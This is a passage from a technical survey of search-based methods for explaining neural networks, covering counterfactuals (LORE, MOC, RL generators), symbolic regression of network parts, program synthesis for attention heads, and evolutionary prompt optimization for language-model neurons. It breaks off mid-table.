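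NSGA-II maximised both this fidelity and how well the features in the rules matched those that a separate method rated as important for the model's predictions. The second objective partly guards against rules that match the model's outputs but use the wrong features, though the ratings are themselves estimates. Fidelity was between 0.854 and 0.859 on three versions of the data. One rule set has a rule that flags firms at least nine years old whose cash flow is no more than 2 per cent of their assets, and another about accumulated losses.

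Fabbretti and colleagues conclude that the model has picked up economically meaningful signals. Their figures support this for most of the model's outputs, but not for about a seventh of them. When they added features that summarise each firm's history, the rules predicted the model's outputs equally well (fidelity stayed at 0.854) but relied less on the features that appeared to drive those outputs (the match with the important features fell from 0.697 to 0.591).

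## Local rules and counterfactuals for a single decision

When a bank's neural network refuses an applicant, she wants to know why and what would have changed the decision. She doesn't need rules that cover every other customer. Her explanation can be short even if no short rule set describes the whole network. The decision boundary, which separates the inputs the network approves from those it refuses, may be very complicated overall but simple near any one applicant, as a long curve is almost straight over a short stretch.

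Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, tested this idea on German credit data. They compared small decision trees, each fitted around one customer, with a single tree fitted to all the test customers. The local trees matched the target model's output for the customer being explained 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the single tree. Both figures are averages over three kinds of target model, one of which was a neural network.

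The decision boundary can be as complex near one applicant as it is overall. A network that adds up forty small influences still uses all forty near any one applicant, so no short rule describes it accurately there either. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it is only a claim that one particular changed application would get a different answer. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it on that application.

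### Evolved inputs and a fitted tree

LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, produces both a rule and a set of counterfactuals. Its genetic algorithm searches for inputs close to the applicant's, half with the same output as hers and half with the other output. LORE then fits a decision tree to those inputs and extracts the rule and the counterfactuals from the tree.

For an applicant x, a candidate input z and a target model b, the two fitness functions are:

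- same output: I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)
- different output: I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose the network refuses both the applicant and a candidate at distance 0.1 from her. The candidate scores 1.9 on the first function and 0.9 on the second. An exact copy of the applicant scores only 1 and 0, because the last term cancels the advantage of being at distance zero. Any input with the wanted output scores at least 1, and any input without it scores less than 1, so the output takes priority over closeness.

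The program runs the algorithm once with each function. In the main experiments, each run starts with 500 copies of the applicant and lasts ten generations. Crossover swaps feature values between two inputs, and mutation draws a new value according to how often each value occurs in the data. A standard program then fits a decision tree to the resulting 1,000 inputs and the target model's outputs. Each explanation takes roughly 10,000 queries to the target model.

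LORE gets the rule by following the applicant's path through the tree. In an example from the paper, a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800 asks for a loan, and the path gives the rule "refuse if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900". For the counterfactuals, LORE keeps the paths to approval on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions. The clerk fails only one condition on each of two paths, so the tree would approve the loan if the clerk had an income above 900 or a different kind of job. LORE drops two other paths because they would require two changes each.

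The fitness functions do not evaluate the rule, so the explanation can be wrong even when evolution succeeds. Guidotti and colleagues tested how well the tree matched the target model on census, criminal-risk and credit data. It matched almost perfectly on the evolved inputs, with a score of 0.993, but these were the inputs used to fit it. On the case to be explained, it matched 96.2 per cent of the time. When they used the counterfactual rules to create changed inputs, the tree and the model agreed on only 58.8 per cent of them.

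The changed inputs fail so often partly because LORE makes the smallest change that crosses the tree's threshold. If the tree's threshold is 900 and the network's is 950, the clerk who reaches 901 is refused again. Still, the evolved inputs did better than four other ways of choosing inputs near the case, such as taking the nearest real ones or adding random ones. With those methods, agreement on the counterfactuals was between 35 and 50 per cent.

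For neural networks, LORE did not clearly outperform LIME, an older method that fits a linear model to random variations of the input. LIME's model matched the network's output for the case being explained more often on the credit data (1.00 against 0.98) and the census data (0.998 against 0.918), while LORE's decision tree did so more often on the criminal-risk data (0.987 against 0.902).

### Counterfactuals with four objectives

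A search can also look for counterfactuals directly and test each candidate on the target model, with no tree in between. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, did this with a method called MOC. It minimises four objectives:

- o₁, the distance between the model's prediction and the desired range (zero inside the range)
- o₂, the distance from the original input, which is the average change over all features; a numerical change counts as a share of the feature's range in the data, and a categorical change counts as 1
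- o₃, the number of features changed
- o₄, the distance from the nearest training case, calculated in the same way as o₂

The last objective is meant to keep counterfactuals plausible, on the assumption that an input close to a real one could itself be real.

In an invented example, a bank's network refuses an applicant aged 30 with an income of 28,000, debts of 12,000 and savings of 2,000. In the bank's data, income has a range of 100,000, debts 40,000 and savings 50,000. The network would approve two changed versions of the application, whose distances from the nearest earlier applicant are 0.03 and 0.01.

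| Counterfactual | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: debts fall to 4,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.03 |
| B: income rises to 32,000 and savings to 4,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 |

A changes fewer features, while B is closer to both the applicant and the data, so neither dominates the other. The applicant may find one much easier to achieve, but the program can't determine which. A third counterfactual that cut debts further than A does, to 2,000, would survive only if it lay closer to a real applicant than A does.

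MOC uses NSGA-II with several changes. Its crowding distance counts differences in the features as well as in the objectives, so A and B could both survive even if their scores were almost equal. The user can fix features such as age, and can have candidates that miss the desired output ranked last. An optional mutation method draws each new value from those that are likely given the applicant's other features.

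Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman in the German credit data who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The target model, a support vector machine, gave her a probability of 0.41 of being a good risk. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 raised the probability to at least 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86 per cent reduced the amount. This agreement suggests that the loan's duration affected the model's prediction for her. The agreement is weaker evidence about actual credit risk, since the model's accuracy was only 0.64.

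They also compared MOC with other methods on ten data sets, using ten cases from each and five kinds of target model, including a neural network with one hidden layer. MOC's counterfactuals dominated all those from DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals. Against Recourse, which works only on linear models, MOC dominated more than 90 per cent of the counterfactuals on two of six data sets but as few as 31 per cent on another, because Recourse often stayed closer to the original input. The comparison favours MOC, since it judges all methods by the four objectives that MOC minimises. But MOC also beat random search with the same number of trials, so the evolutionary search itself improved the results. Researchers still use MOC's code, for instance in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025).

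### Generators trained by reinforcement learning

LORE and MOC run a new search for every applicant. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) instead trains a network once to turn any input into a counterfactual. The reward is 1 if the target model assigns the desired class to the changed input and 0 otherwise.

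The generator uses a pretrained network to compress an input into a short list of numbers. It then proposes a new list, which a decoder turns back into an application. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the input and the proposed list. This gives the generator a gradient to follow even when the target model has none. Two further terms, separate from the reward, discourage large changes and unrealistic inputs. The user can also set limits, such as allowing age only to rise and keeping marital status fixed. In one example, the target model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for a 40-year-old salesman who finished high school. When the generator changes his education to a master's degree and his job to white-collar work, the prediction switches to more than $50,000.

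Samoilescu and colleagues compared methods by validity, the percentage of counterfactuals to which the target model gives the desired class.

| Method | Census | Breast cancer | Forest cover | Bank marketing | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 18.1 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.5 |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 91.0 | 40.9 |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
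| Nearest training case | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained generator | 98.6 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |

Samoilescu and colleagues cut LORE's population tenfold to fit a limit of ten seconds per case, so its low scores are not a fair measure of the method. The problem with the genetic version of DiCE is that it adds closeness and the change of class into one weighted sum, so a candidate can score well by staying close to the original without changing the class.

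Random search had higher validity than the trained generator on all five data sets. But the generator changed numerical features much less, by 0.19 standardised units on the census data against 1.76 for random search, although it changed more of the categorical ones. It also produced counterfactuals for up to 1,000 cases in a few seconds, while the other methods, at ten seconds per case, could take up to 2.7 hours.

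But the generator needs training first. At 100,000 steps with 128 cases each, training takes at least 12.8 million queries to the target model. MOC uses about 3,500 queries per case at its benchmark settings, so the generator uses fewer queries in total only after roughly 3,700 cases. Training also fixes the balance between objectives in advance. When Samoilescu and colleagues raised the weight on keeping changes small from 0.1 to 0.5 in a simpler version of the generator, average validity fell from 96 to 85 per cent. A user who wants a different balance has to train another generator, whereas MOC returns a whole front of trade-offs from one run.

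None of the target models in the table is a neural network. Samoilescu and colleagues also applied the method to networks that classify images of digits and faces, but for these networks they show sample counterfactuals and do not report a validity rate.

*ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to build a counterfactual through a sequence of feature changes. *PAR* (2026) trains a generator once and compares it with methods that optimise each case separately. Some of those methods achieved slightly higher validity, but usually needed much more computation. Small differences in validity mean little here, because *PAR* tests its own counterfactuals on a classifier that uses coarser, binned features and the other methods' counterfactuals on a classifier that uses the raw features.

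### Feature importance from a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can also train an explainer to show which parts of an input a decision depends on. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) describes a method called FEX, in which the explainer gives each feature of an input, such as a patch of an image, a probability of being kept. The program samples masks from these probabilities, hides the features each mask leaves out and runs the target model on the rest. The reward is the model's output for the class being explained divided by the number of features kept. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 with ten patches visible and 0.6 with four, the rewards are 0.08 and 0.15, so training favours the mask that keeps four. After training, the probability of keeping a feature serves as the measure of its importance.

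Pan and colleagues derive this reward from an average over all possible masks, weighted by their rewards. However, an explainer maximises its expected reward by always choosing the best mask. A bonus for randomness discourages this, but its weight is only 0.00001. The trained probabilities may therefore differ considerably from the average they are supposed to approximate.

On one graphics processor, FEX took 7 seconds to explain 1,000 photograph classifications by a vision transformer, a type of neural network. RISE, which tries many random masks on each image, took 260 seconds, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradients over many versions of the image, took 312 seconds. FEX's time excludes its training on 1.3 million images.

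Pan and colleagues measured quality by hiding patches from most to least important and tracking the network's accuracy. A lower average is better because it means the network relied on the hidden patches. FEX scored 0.322, compared with 0.365 for AttLRP, a method designed for transformers, 0.504 for RISE and 0.635 for a random order. A version of FEX trained on only 50,000 images scored 0.357. In the reverse test, which hides the least important patches first, a higher average is better. This version scored 0.689 there, below RISE at 0.723. FEX is fast, but it needs a large training set.

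Another test checked whether the important patches fell inside human-drawn outlines of the object. FEX placed 81.7 per cent of them correctly and AttLRP 81.6 per cent. But a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful explanation would score badly for highlighting that water. The hiding test is better evidence about the network because it changes the input and measures the effect, although images with missing patches are unlike those most networks are trained on.

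### Agreement between runs

LORE may give two different explanations for the same decision because its genetic algorithm involves chance. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times per case and compared the features in the resulting rules. They divided the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either. Two rules with four features each, three of them shared, would score 0.6. In explaining neural networks, LORE averaged 0.69 on the credit data, 0.83 on the criminal-risk data and 0.81 on the census data. Anchor, another rule-based method, averaged 0.53, 0.79 and 0.65. The measure ignores thresholds, so "income at most 900" and "income at most 1,500" count as full agreement.

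Dandl and colleagues regard variety as an advantage, since several changes may each be enough to reverse a decision. Two runs of MOC that return different counterfactuals can both be right, because MOC has checked the target model's output for each one. Two different rules for the same decision are harder to reconcile, because each is meant to give the reason for it.

Samoilescu and colleagues point out that a trained generator always returns the same output for the same input. This consistency is easy to achieve and is little evidence about the network. A second generator trained from a different random start might return a different output. Samoilescu and colleagues report how the average scores vary over three starts, but not whether individual counterfactuals agree. Pan and colleagues likewise average their scores over three trained explainers without comparing the explanations.

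### Plausibility and the evaluations of 2026

A counterfactual can be valid and still describe a person who could not exist. Dandl and colleagues give the example of a patient from diabetes data with a plasma glucose level of 120 and eleven pregnancies. Two of the six counterfactuals they show from MOC reduce her glucose to about 3, far too low for a conscious patient, and her pregnancies to 6.35. The user could have held the number of pregnancies constant, and storing it as a whole number would have avoided the fraction. But o₄ allowed the glucose values because it averages over all eight features, so seven ordinary values can offset an absurd one.

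Other measures of plausibility have their own problems. Samoilescu and colleagues measure how far the counterfactuals as a group differ from training cases of the desired class. On the spam data and for one class of the breast cancer data, real training cases chosen as counterfactuals scored as clearly less realistic than the generated ones. Since a real case can't be unrealistic, this is at least as much a warning about the measure as the strong result for their method that they call it. The nearest cases of the desired class are probably an unusual selection, which makes them score worse. According to *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rival method, LORE has a related weakness because it fits its tree to generated inputs that change the distribution of the original data.

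There is still no agreed measure of a counterfactual's plausibility. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), which also uses a reward to find counterfactuals, calls a counterfactual plausible if a network trained to reconstruct real cases can reconstruct it with little error, while *PAR* uses a model of how probable each input is. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 data sets, calls the evaluation of counterfactuals fundamentally under-specified and standardizes the data, target models and definitions to make results comparable.

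*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested found counterfactuals that worked much less reliably on the Power data set than on Concrete. The methods that optimise for plausibility produced plausible counterfactuals on both, while the others did much worse on Power. An early gradient-descent method often found no valid counterfactual on Power, because it can get stuck in local minima. These results support having an explicit plausibility objective, as MOC does, but they also mean that a high score on one data set is a poor guide to performance on another.

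Plausibility depends on the target model as well as on the search. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) used counterfactuals to train the target models. A measure of implausibility then fell by around 10 per cent on three real-world data sets and by almost 60 per cent on another, called Circ, but the paper found no significant effect on two more. So a search may return implausible counterfactuals because the network's output really does change at implausible inputs. An applicant has no use for such a counterfactual, but a developer might learn more about the network from it than from a plausible one.

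## Formulas and programs fitted to what a network computes

A search can also target a single internal part of a network. A program records the part's inputs and outputs, then looks for a formula or a short piece of code that computes the outputs from the inputs. The part usually has fewer inputs than the whole network and computes something simpler. An experimenter can then replace the part with the formula or code, run the network again and see what changes.

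### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form of equation, such as a straight line, and fits only the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. It usually uses genetic programming, which represents each candidate formula as a tree. The tree for 5m/r², for example, has a division at the top, with 5 × m on one branch and r² on the other. Crossover could replace the r² branch with log r from another formula, which gives 5m/log r. Mutation could turn r² into r³. Any branch that returns a number can replace any other, so the result is always a formula, though it may not be useful.

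A longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one, because it can contain the shorter one and add a correction. The program therefore keeps the best formula it finds at each length, and the user needs a rule for choosing among them.

### A network that learns forces

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) searched for formulas that fit what networks compute when they predict how particles move. They generated the data from known force laws, so they could check which laws the search recovered.

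The target model was a graph network with two main parts, a message function and a node function. The message function takes the properties of two particles, such as mass, charge and position, and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives, and the node function turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, the forces on a particle add up in the same way, and the total divided by the mass is the acceleration. A message could therefore act as a force, but training does not require this because the data contain only accelerations. A message can also have 100 components, whereas a force in a plane has two.

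Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network, three of which were designed to make the messages compact. They then tried to recover four force laws from each version, in two and three dimensions.

| Version | Messages | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 components, no restriction | 0 of 8 |
| KL | 100 noisy components, with a penalty for differing from pure noise | 4 of 8 |
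| L1 | 100 components, with a penalty on their absolute size | 6 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 2 or 3 components, to match the dimensions of the space | 8 of 8 |

Compact messages help for a mathematical reason. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and we ignore mass for simplicity, the node function turns a single neighbour's message into one force and the sum of several neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. Applying the function to a sum must therefore give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results, so the function is linear. If a message has as many components as a force, we can also invert the function, so each component of the message must be a weighted sum of the components of the force. With 100 components we can't invert it, because its output may not depend on most of what the messages contain.

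The measurements agree with this argument. For a force that falls off as 1/r in two dimensions, weighted sums of the true force accounted for all the variation in the L1 network's main message components (R² = 1.000) and none of it in the standard network's (R² = 0.000). Yet the two networks predicted accelerations about equally well, with test errors of 0.079 and 0.077. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a network's messages are readable. The search finds force laws in networks trained to have simple internal parts, but it might find nothing in an ordinary network trained for the same task.

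### Choosing between error and length

Cranmer and colleagues took 5,000 examples of the inputs and outputs of the message component that varied most and gave them to Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas with a genetic algorithm. They made the search easier by replacing the raw positions with the displacements Δx and Δy and the distance r. A formula's complexity is the number of operators, constants and variables in it, with some operations, such as logarithms and if-statements, counting three times.

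To choose a formula, they scored each one against the next simpler one on the list, dividing the fall in the logarithm of the error by the increase in complexity. The table gives some candidates for the 1/r force, with scores calculated from the published errors.

| Formula for the message component | Complexity | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx / r² | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
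| −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx) / r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula has complexity 16 and the right form. The horizontal part of a 1/r force is proportional to Δx/r times 1/r, or Δx/r², and the vertical part is proportional to Δy/r². The coefficients 4.59 and −15.5 only reflect how this particular network mixes the two directions. The mass of the receiving particle, m₁, is absent because this network's messages are contributions to acceleration rather than forces. The force is proportional to m₁, and dividing it by m₁ to get the acceleration cancels the mass.

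The rule is less decisive for the 1/r² force. The published errors give a formula with complexity 12 a score of 0.435 and one with complexity 20 a score of 0.416. Both have the right dependence on distance, but the shorter one leaves out Δx and has almost nine times the error. A slightly different way of counting complexity would reverse the choice, just as a different length penalty changes which rule set is chosen.

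### Recovered laws and faithful formulas

In these experiments, a formula counts as a recovery if it matches the law in the simulation, which is different from matching what the network computes. The L1 networks failed on both simulations of charged particles. Their main message components had almost no linear relation to the true force (R² of 0.004 and 0.002), so these components probably did not contain the force. Even a formula that described them perfectly would have counted as a failure, because it would not have been the law of electric charges.

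The count is also a little uncertain. It includes the KL network's recovery of the spring law in three dimensions as a success, but the paper elsewhere gives 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz as an example of a failed formula for the same case. That formula can't be the spring law because it has no r. The difference may come from the software, since Cranmer and colleagues used Eureqa for the examples and their own program, PySR, for the count.

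When the formula matches the true law, the evidence about the network is fairly good, because the search fitted the formula to numbers from inside the network, with a small error, and had no access to the true law. The formula then explains the message function, at least for inputs like those in the training data.

### Why it helps to fit the parts separately

Symbolic regression on the raw data failed. Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the features of all the particles in a six-particle simulation and used it to search for a formula for the acceleration of one of them. Even after the search converged, the formulas fitted very poorly. One formula divided by expressions containing the vertical position of a single other particle, which makes no physical sense.

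Searching for several formulas at once is hard because the numbers of candidates multiply. Suppose the true relationship applies a function g to each neighbour, adds up the results and applies another function f to the total. If there are 10⁹ plausible formulas for each function, searching for both together means 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means two searches of 10⁹. At a million candidates a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years together but about 33 minutes separately. A genetic algorithm doesn't try every formula, but the same difference in scale applies.

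Separate searches need data on what g outputs for each neighbour, but the raw data contain only the final result. The trained network supplies those outputs, because a program can read every message. This use of neural networks has little to do with explaining them. The network breaks a hard problem into easier ones, which symbolic regression then solves.

Cranmer and colleagues also applied this approach to energy. They trained another network to add up an energy for each particle and each pair, and to derive the motion from the total. For charged particles, the search found the correct form for the pair energy, 0.0019q₁q₂/r plus terms that don't affect the motion.

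### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem for which nobody knew the exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict the density around each halo, relative to its surroundings, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. Their data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos. After training with the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components was active, so the search needed just one formula for the messages and one for the node function. Together these gave:

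- predicted excess density of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)
- eᵢ = the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

M is a halo's mass, d is the distance between two halos, and the seven Cs are constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula and 0.421 for always predicting the same value. The hand-designed formula adds up all the mass within 20 distance units. The new formula is more similar to it than it looks, because the fitted value of the exponent C₇ is about 20, which makes neighbours within a certain distance count almost fully and those beyond it hardly at all.

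To test the method on unseen conditions, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest halos, about a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form, which suggests the form doesn't depend on the details of one training run.

| Model | Average error, training halos | Average error, unseen dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
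| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but much more accurate on dense ones. As with NeuroRule's rules for unusual patients, this greater accuracy makes it a worse model of the network. The formula's predictions for the dense halos must differ from the network's by at least 0.053 on average, because that is the difference between their average errors.

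Another, simpler reason not to regard this formula as an explanation of the network is that only its form comes from the network, not its constants. Small errors build up when a program fits formulas to several parts of a network and joins them, so Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the simulation data. The formula replaces the network, and astronomers who want to understand dark matter may well prefer it.

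### Formulas written by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can search for formulas too. *Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) trained a small recurrent network to write them one symbol at a time. The network starts at the top of the formula's tree and finishes each branch before starting the next, so sin(cx)/log(y) becomes ÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y. The sequence needs no brackets because division always takes two arguments and sine takes one. Before choosing each symbol, the network receives the symbol directly above that position in the tree and the one beside it, if they exist.

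The program can rule out unwanted formulas while the network generates them. It sets the probability of a symbol to zero if the symbol would put a sine inside a cosine, take the logarithm of an exponential, or make the formula longer than 30 symbols. Genetic programming has to create such formulas before rejecting them.

The reward is 1/(1 + E), where E is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the values to be predicted. A perfect formula gets a reward of 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0.5. The program fits the constants before it calculates the reward, so a bad constant doesn't lower the reward of a formula with the right form.

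An ordinary policy gradient raises the average reward, which is the wrong aim when searching for a formula, because the search needs only one success. A network that always writes formulas with a reward of 0.7 has a higher average than one that writes a perfect formula one time in ten and otherwise scores 0.2 (0.7 against 0.28), but only the second ever finds the answer. An explainer that has to describe many different inputs, by contrast, needs to do well on most of them.

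Petersen and colleagues therefore used a risk-seeking policy gradient. It uses only the best fraction ε of the sampled formulas and weights each one by how far its reward exceeds the cutoff for that fraction. If ε is 0.1, the second network in the example scores 1 and the first still scores 0.7. In one of their tests, the ordinary method reached a higher average reward, but the risk-seeking method found a better formula.

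They ran the method 100 times on each of 12 standard formulas and counted a run as successful only if its formula was algebraically identical to the true one.

| Method | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Risk-seeking policy gradient | 83.6% |
| Eureqa | 73.9% |
| Genetic programming | 60.1% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 46.7% |

The ordinary policy gradient differs from the risk-seeking one only in its training objective, so the objective accounts for the 37-point gap between them. The risk-seeking method's lead over the evolutionary methods varies more from formula to formula. For √x, it succeeded in 96 per cent of runs and Eureqa in none, but for log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) it succeeded in 35 per cent and Eureqa in 85. None of these methods ever recovered x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y.

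Petersen and colleagues fitted these formulas to data from known equations, so the formulas don't explain any network. They used the recurrent network only to search for formulas. But the method could be applied to a network's internal parts, since Cranmer and colleagues point out that other symbolic regression programs could replace Eureqa in their work.

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses the same risk-seeking method to find short formulas for control tasks, in which a policy chooses actions based on the state of a system. If a task needs several actions at once, the search space becomes very large, so the method starts from a neural network that already performs the task and replaces it with formulas one action at a time. Across eight benchmark tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average normalized reward than neural policies trained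 with seven other methods.

The neural policy helps with the search, but the reward measures how well the formulas perform the task, not how closely they imitate the network. A formula is not penalized for solving the task differently from the network. The formulas replace the network, so their users don't need an explanation of it.

### Formulas inside language models

*Weights to Code* is one of two 2026 papers that apply symbolic regression to parts of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It changes the network to suit the search, much as Cranmer and colleagues did. In its "Discrete Transformer", separate small modules do the arithmetic, and PySR fits a formula to the recorded inputs and outputs of each module. Because a module has few inputs and limited capacity, the search can find exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂ instead of approximations. A program then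 substitutes the formulas into one another until only the original input tokens remain, which gives an algorithm for the whole network.

*SymTorch* (2026) presents software that fits formulas to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. One experiment used formulas to replace multilayer perceptron blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. This worked consistently better than skipping the layers or relying only on principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. The comparison suits the experiment's aim, which was to make the model faster and smaller. The result shows that the formulas preserve something useful, but they could still be poor descriptions of what the layers compute.

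### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to write explanations of attention heads and used a score to choose among the explanations. They used neither evolution nor reinforcement learning. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that determine how much information each token takes from other tokens. A head's attention pattern is a table of weights with one row for each token, and each row adds up to 1.

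For each attention head, Hayes and colleagues summarised its strongest weights on some example sentences and asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that would predict the head's whole table of attention weights from the sentence alone. For example, the function might send all attention to the first token or to the previous verb. They then showed the language model the sentences on which its program had done best and worst, and had it revise the program once. Covering all 1,664 heads of four models took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150 in total.

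The score is intersection over union, which is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the second, and the program predicts 1 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.8 and the larger to 1.2, so the score is 0.67.

On *TinyStories*, a collection of simple stories, the median score was as high as 70 per cent. If every row adds up to 1, a program with this score puts about 82 per cent of the attention in the right places. The average scores are 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 74 per cent for TinyLlama in the main text, but 61 and 67 per cent in the appendix. Programs for BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, fitted much worse.

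These scores are for whichever program in the whole collection fitted each head best. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 per cent of TinyLlama's, that program had been written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the collection raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.67. So the language model was not very good at explaining a particular head from its examples, and the good fits came mostly from ranking the programs. The language model's role resembles that of random variation in a genetic algorithm, except that its guesses are much better informed.

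A program can overlap closely with a head's attention pattern and still miss the part that affects the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues tested for this by replacing the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output while the model was running, starting with the best-scoring heads. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

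The programs compare less favourably with removing heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, setting a head's contribution to zero did more damage than using its program at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed. Many of the heads with the best scores attend mostly to the first token and contribute very little, so replacing one with a program does little damage even if the program describes the head poorly.

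The same problem affects the results on question answering. Hayes and colleagues replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant loss of performance, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same results as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so the benchmarks provide little support for that conclusion in these two models. Better evidence comes from perplexity and from replacements beyond the point where deletion starts to reduce performance.

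Even a perfect program would explain only part of what an attention head does. The program predicts which tokens the head takes information from, but the network's own weights still determine what information the head takes and how the head uses it.

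## Inputs evolved to show what a component responds to

One way to explain a component is to find an input that makes its output very large. This is less demanding than finding a formula, which has to predict the output for every input. For example, if a neuron in an image network has its highest value on a picture of stripes, it may detect stripes. Researchers call creating such inputs feature visualization, or "dreaming". The target can be a neuron, which supplies one number in an activation, or a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation.

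The usual alternative is to run the network on a large collection of texts or images and list those that give the highest values. One pass through the collection can cover thousands of neurons, so large surveys need little compute per neuron. But the collection may not contain the input that activates a neuron most, and it may not separate features that usually occur together, such as a topic and the language people write about it in. A search can separate such features by creating combinations that nobody has written.

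### Why text is harder than images

The brightness of a pixel can change gradually, so a program can improve an image by following the gradient, as training does with a network's weights. Text can't change gradually, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "wolf". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which gradient descent can adjust, but the adjusted list usually matches no token, and the nearest token may hardly activate the neuron. Text is also harder to optimize because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

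### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They adapted it from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make chatbots produce harmful answers. For a prompt t, the quantity to maximise is:

- L(t) = f(t) − λ × the average cross-entropy of the tokens in t

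Here f(t) is the neuron's value. A token's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it after the preceding tokens, so predictable text has a low average. In the Pile, a large text collection, 12-token passages average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6 as reasonably normal text.

The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. For each prompt, the program calculates a gradient that estimates how L would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced any token in the prompt. It keeps the 512 most promising tokens for each position and creates 32 children for each prompt, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these. The gradient is only approximate because it assumes that the effect of swapping in a tiny fraction of a token scales up to the whole token, so the program then runs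 the network on all 256 children to get their true scores. There is no crossover, but the mutations are much better targeted than random ones.

The right penalty on unnatural text varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values of the penalty weight λ, between 0.1 and 10, and keeps the best child for each. The children it keeps approximate the Pareto front of activation against fluency. The table gives three prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, with scores calculated from the published figures.

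| Prompt | Neuron's value | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.51 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.38 |
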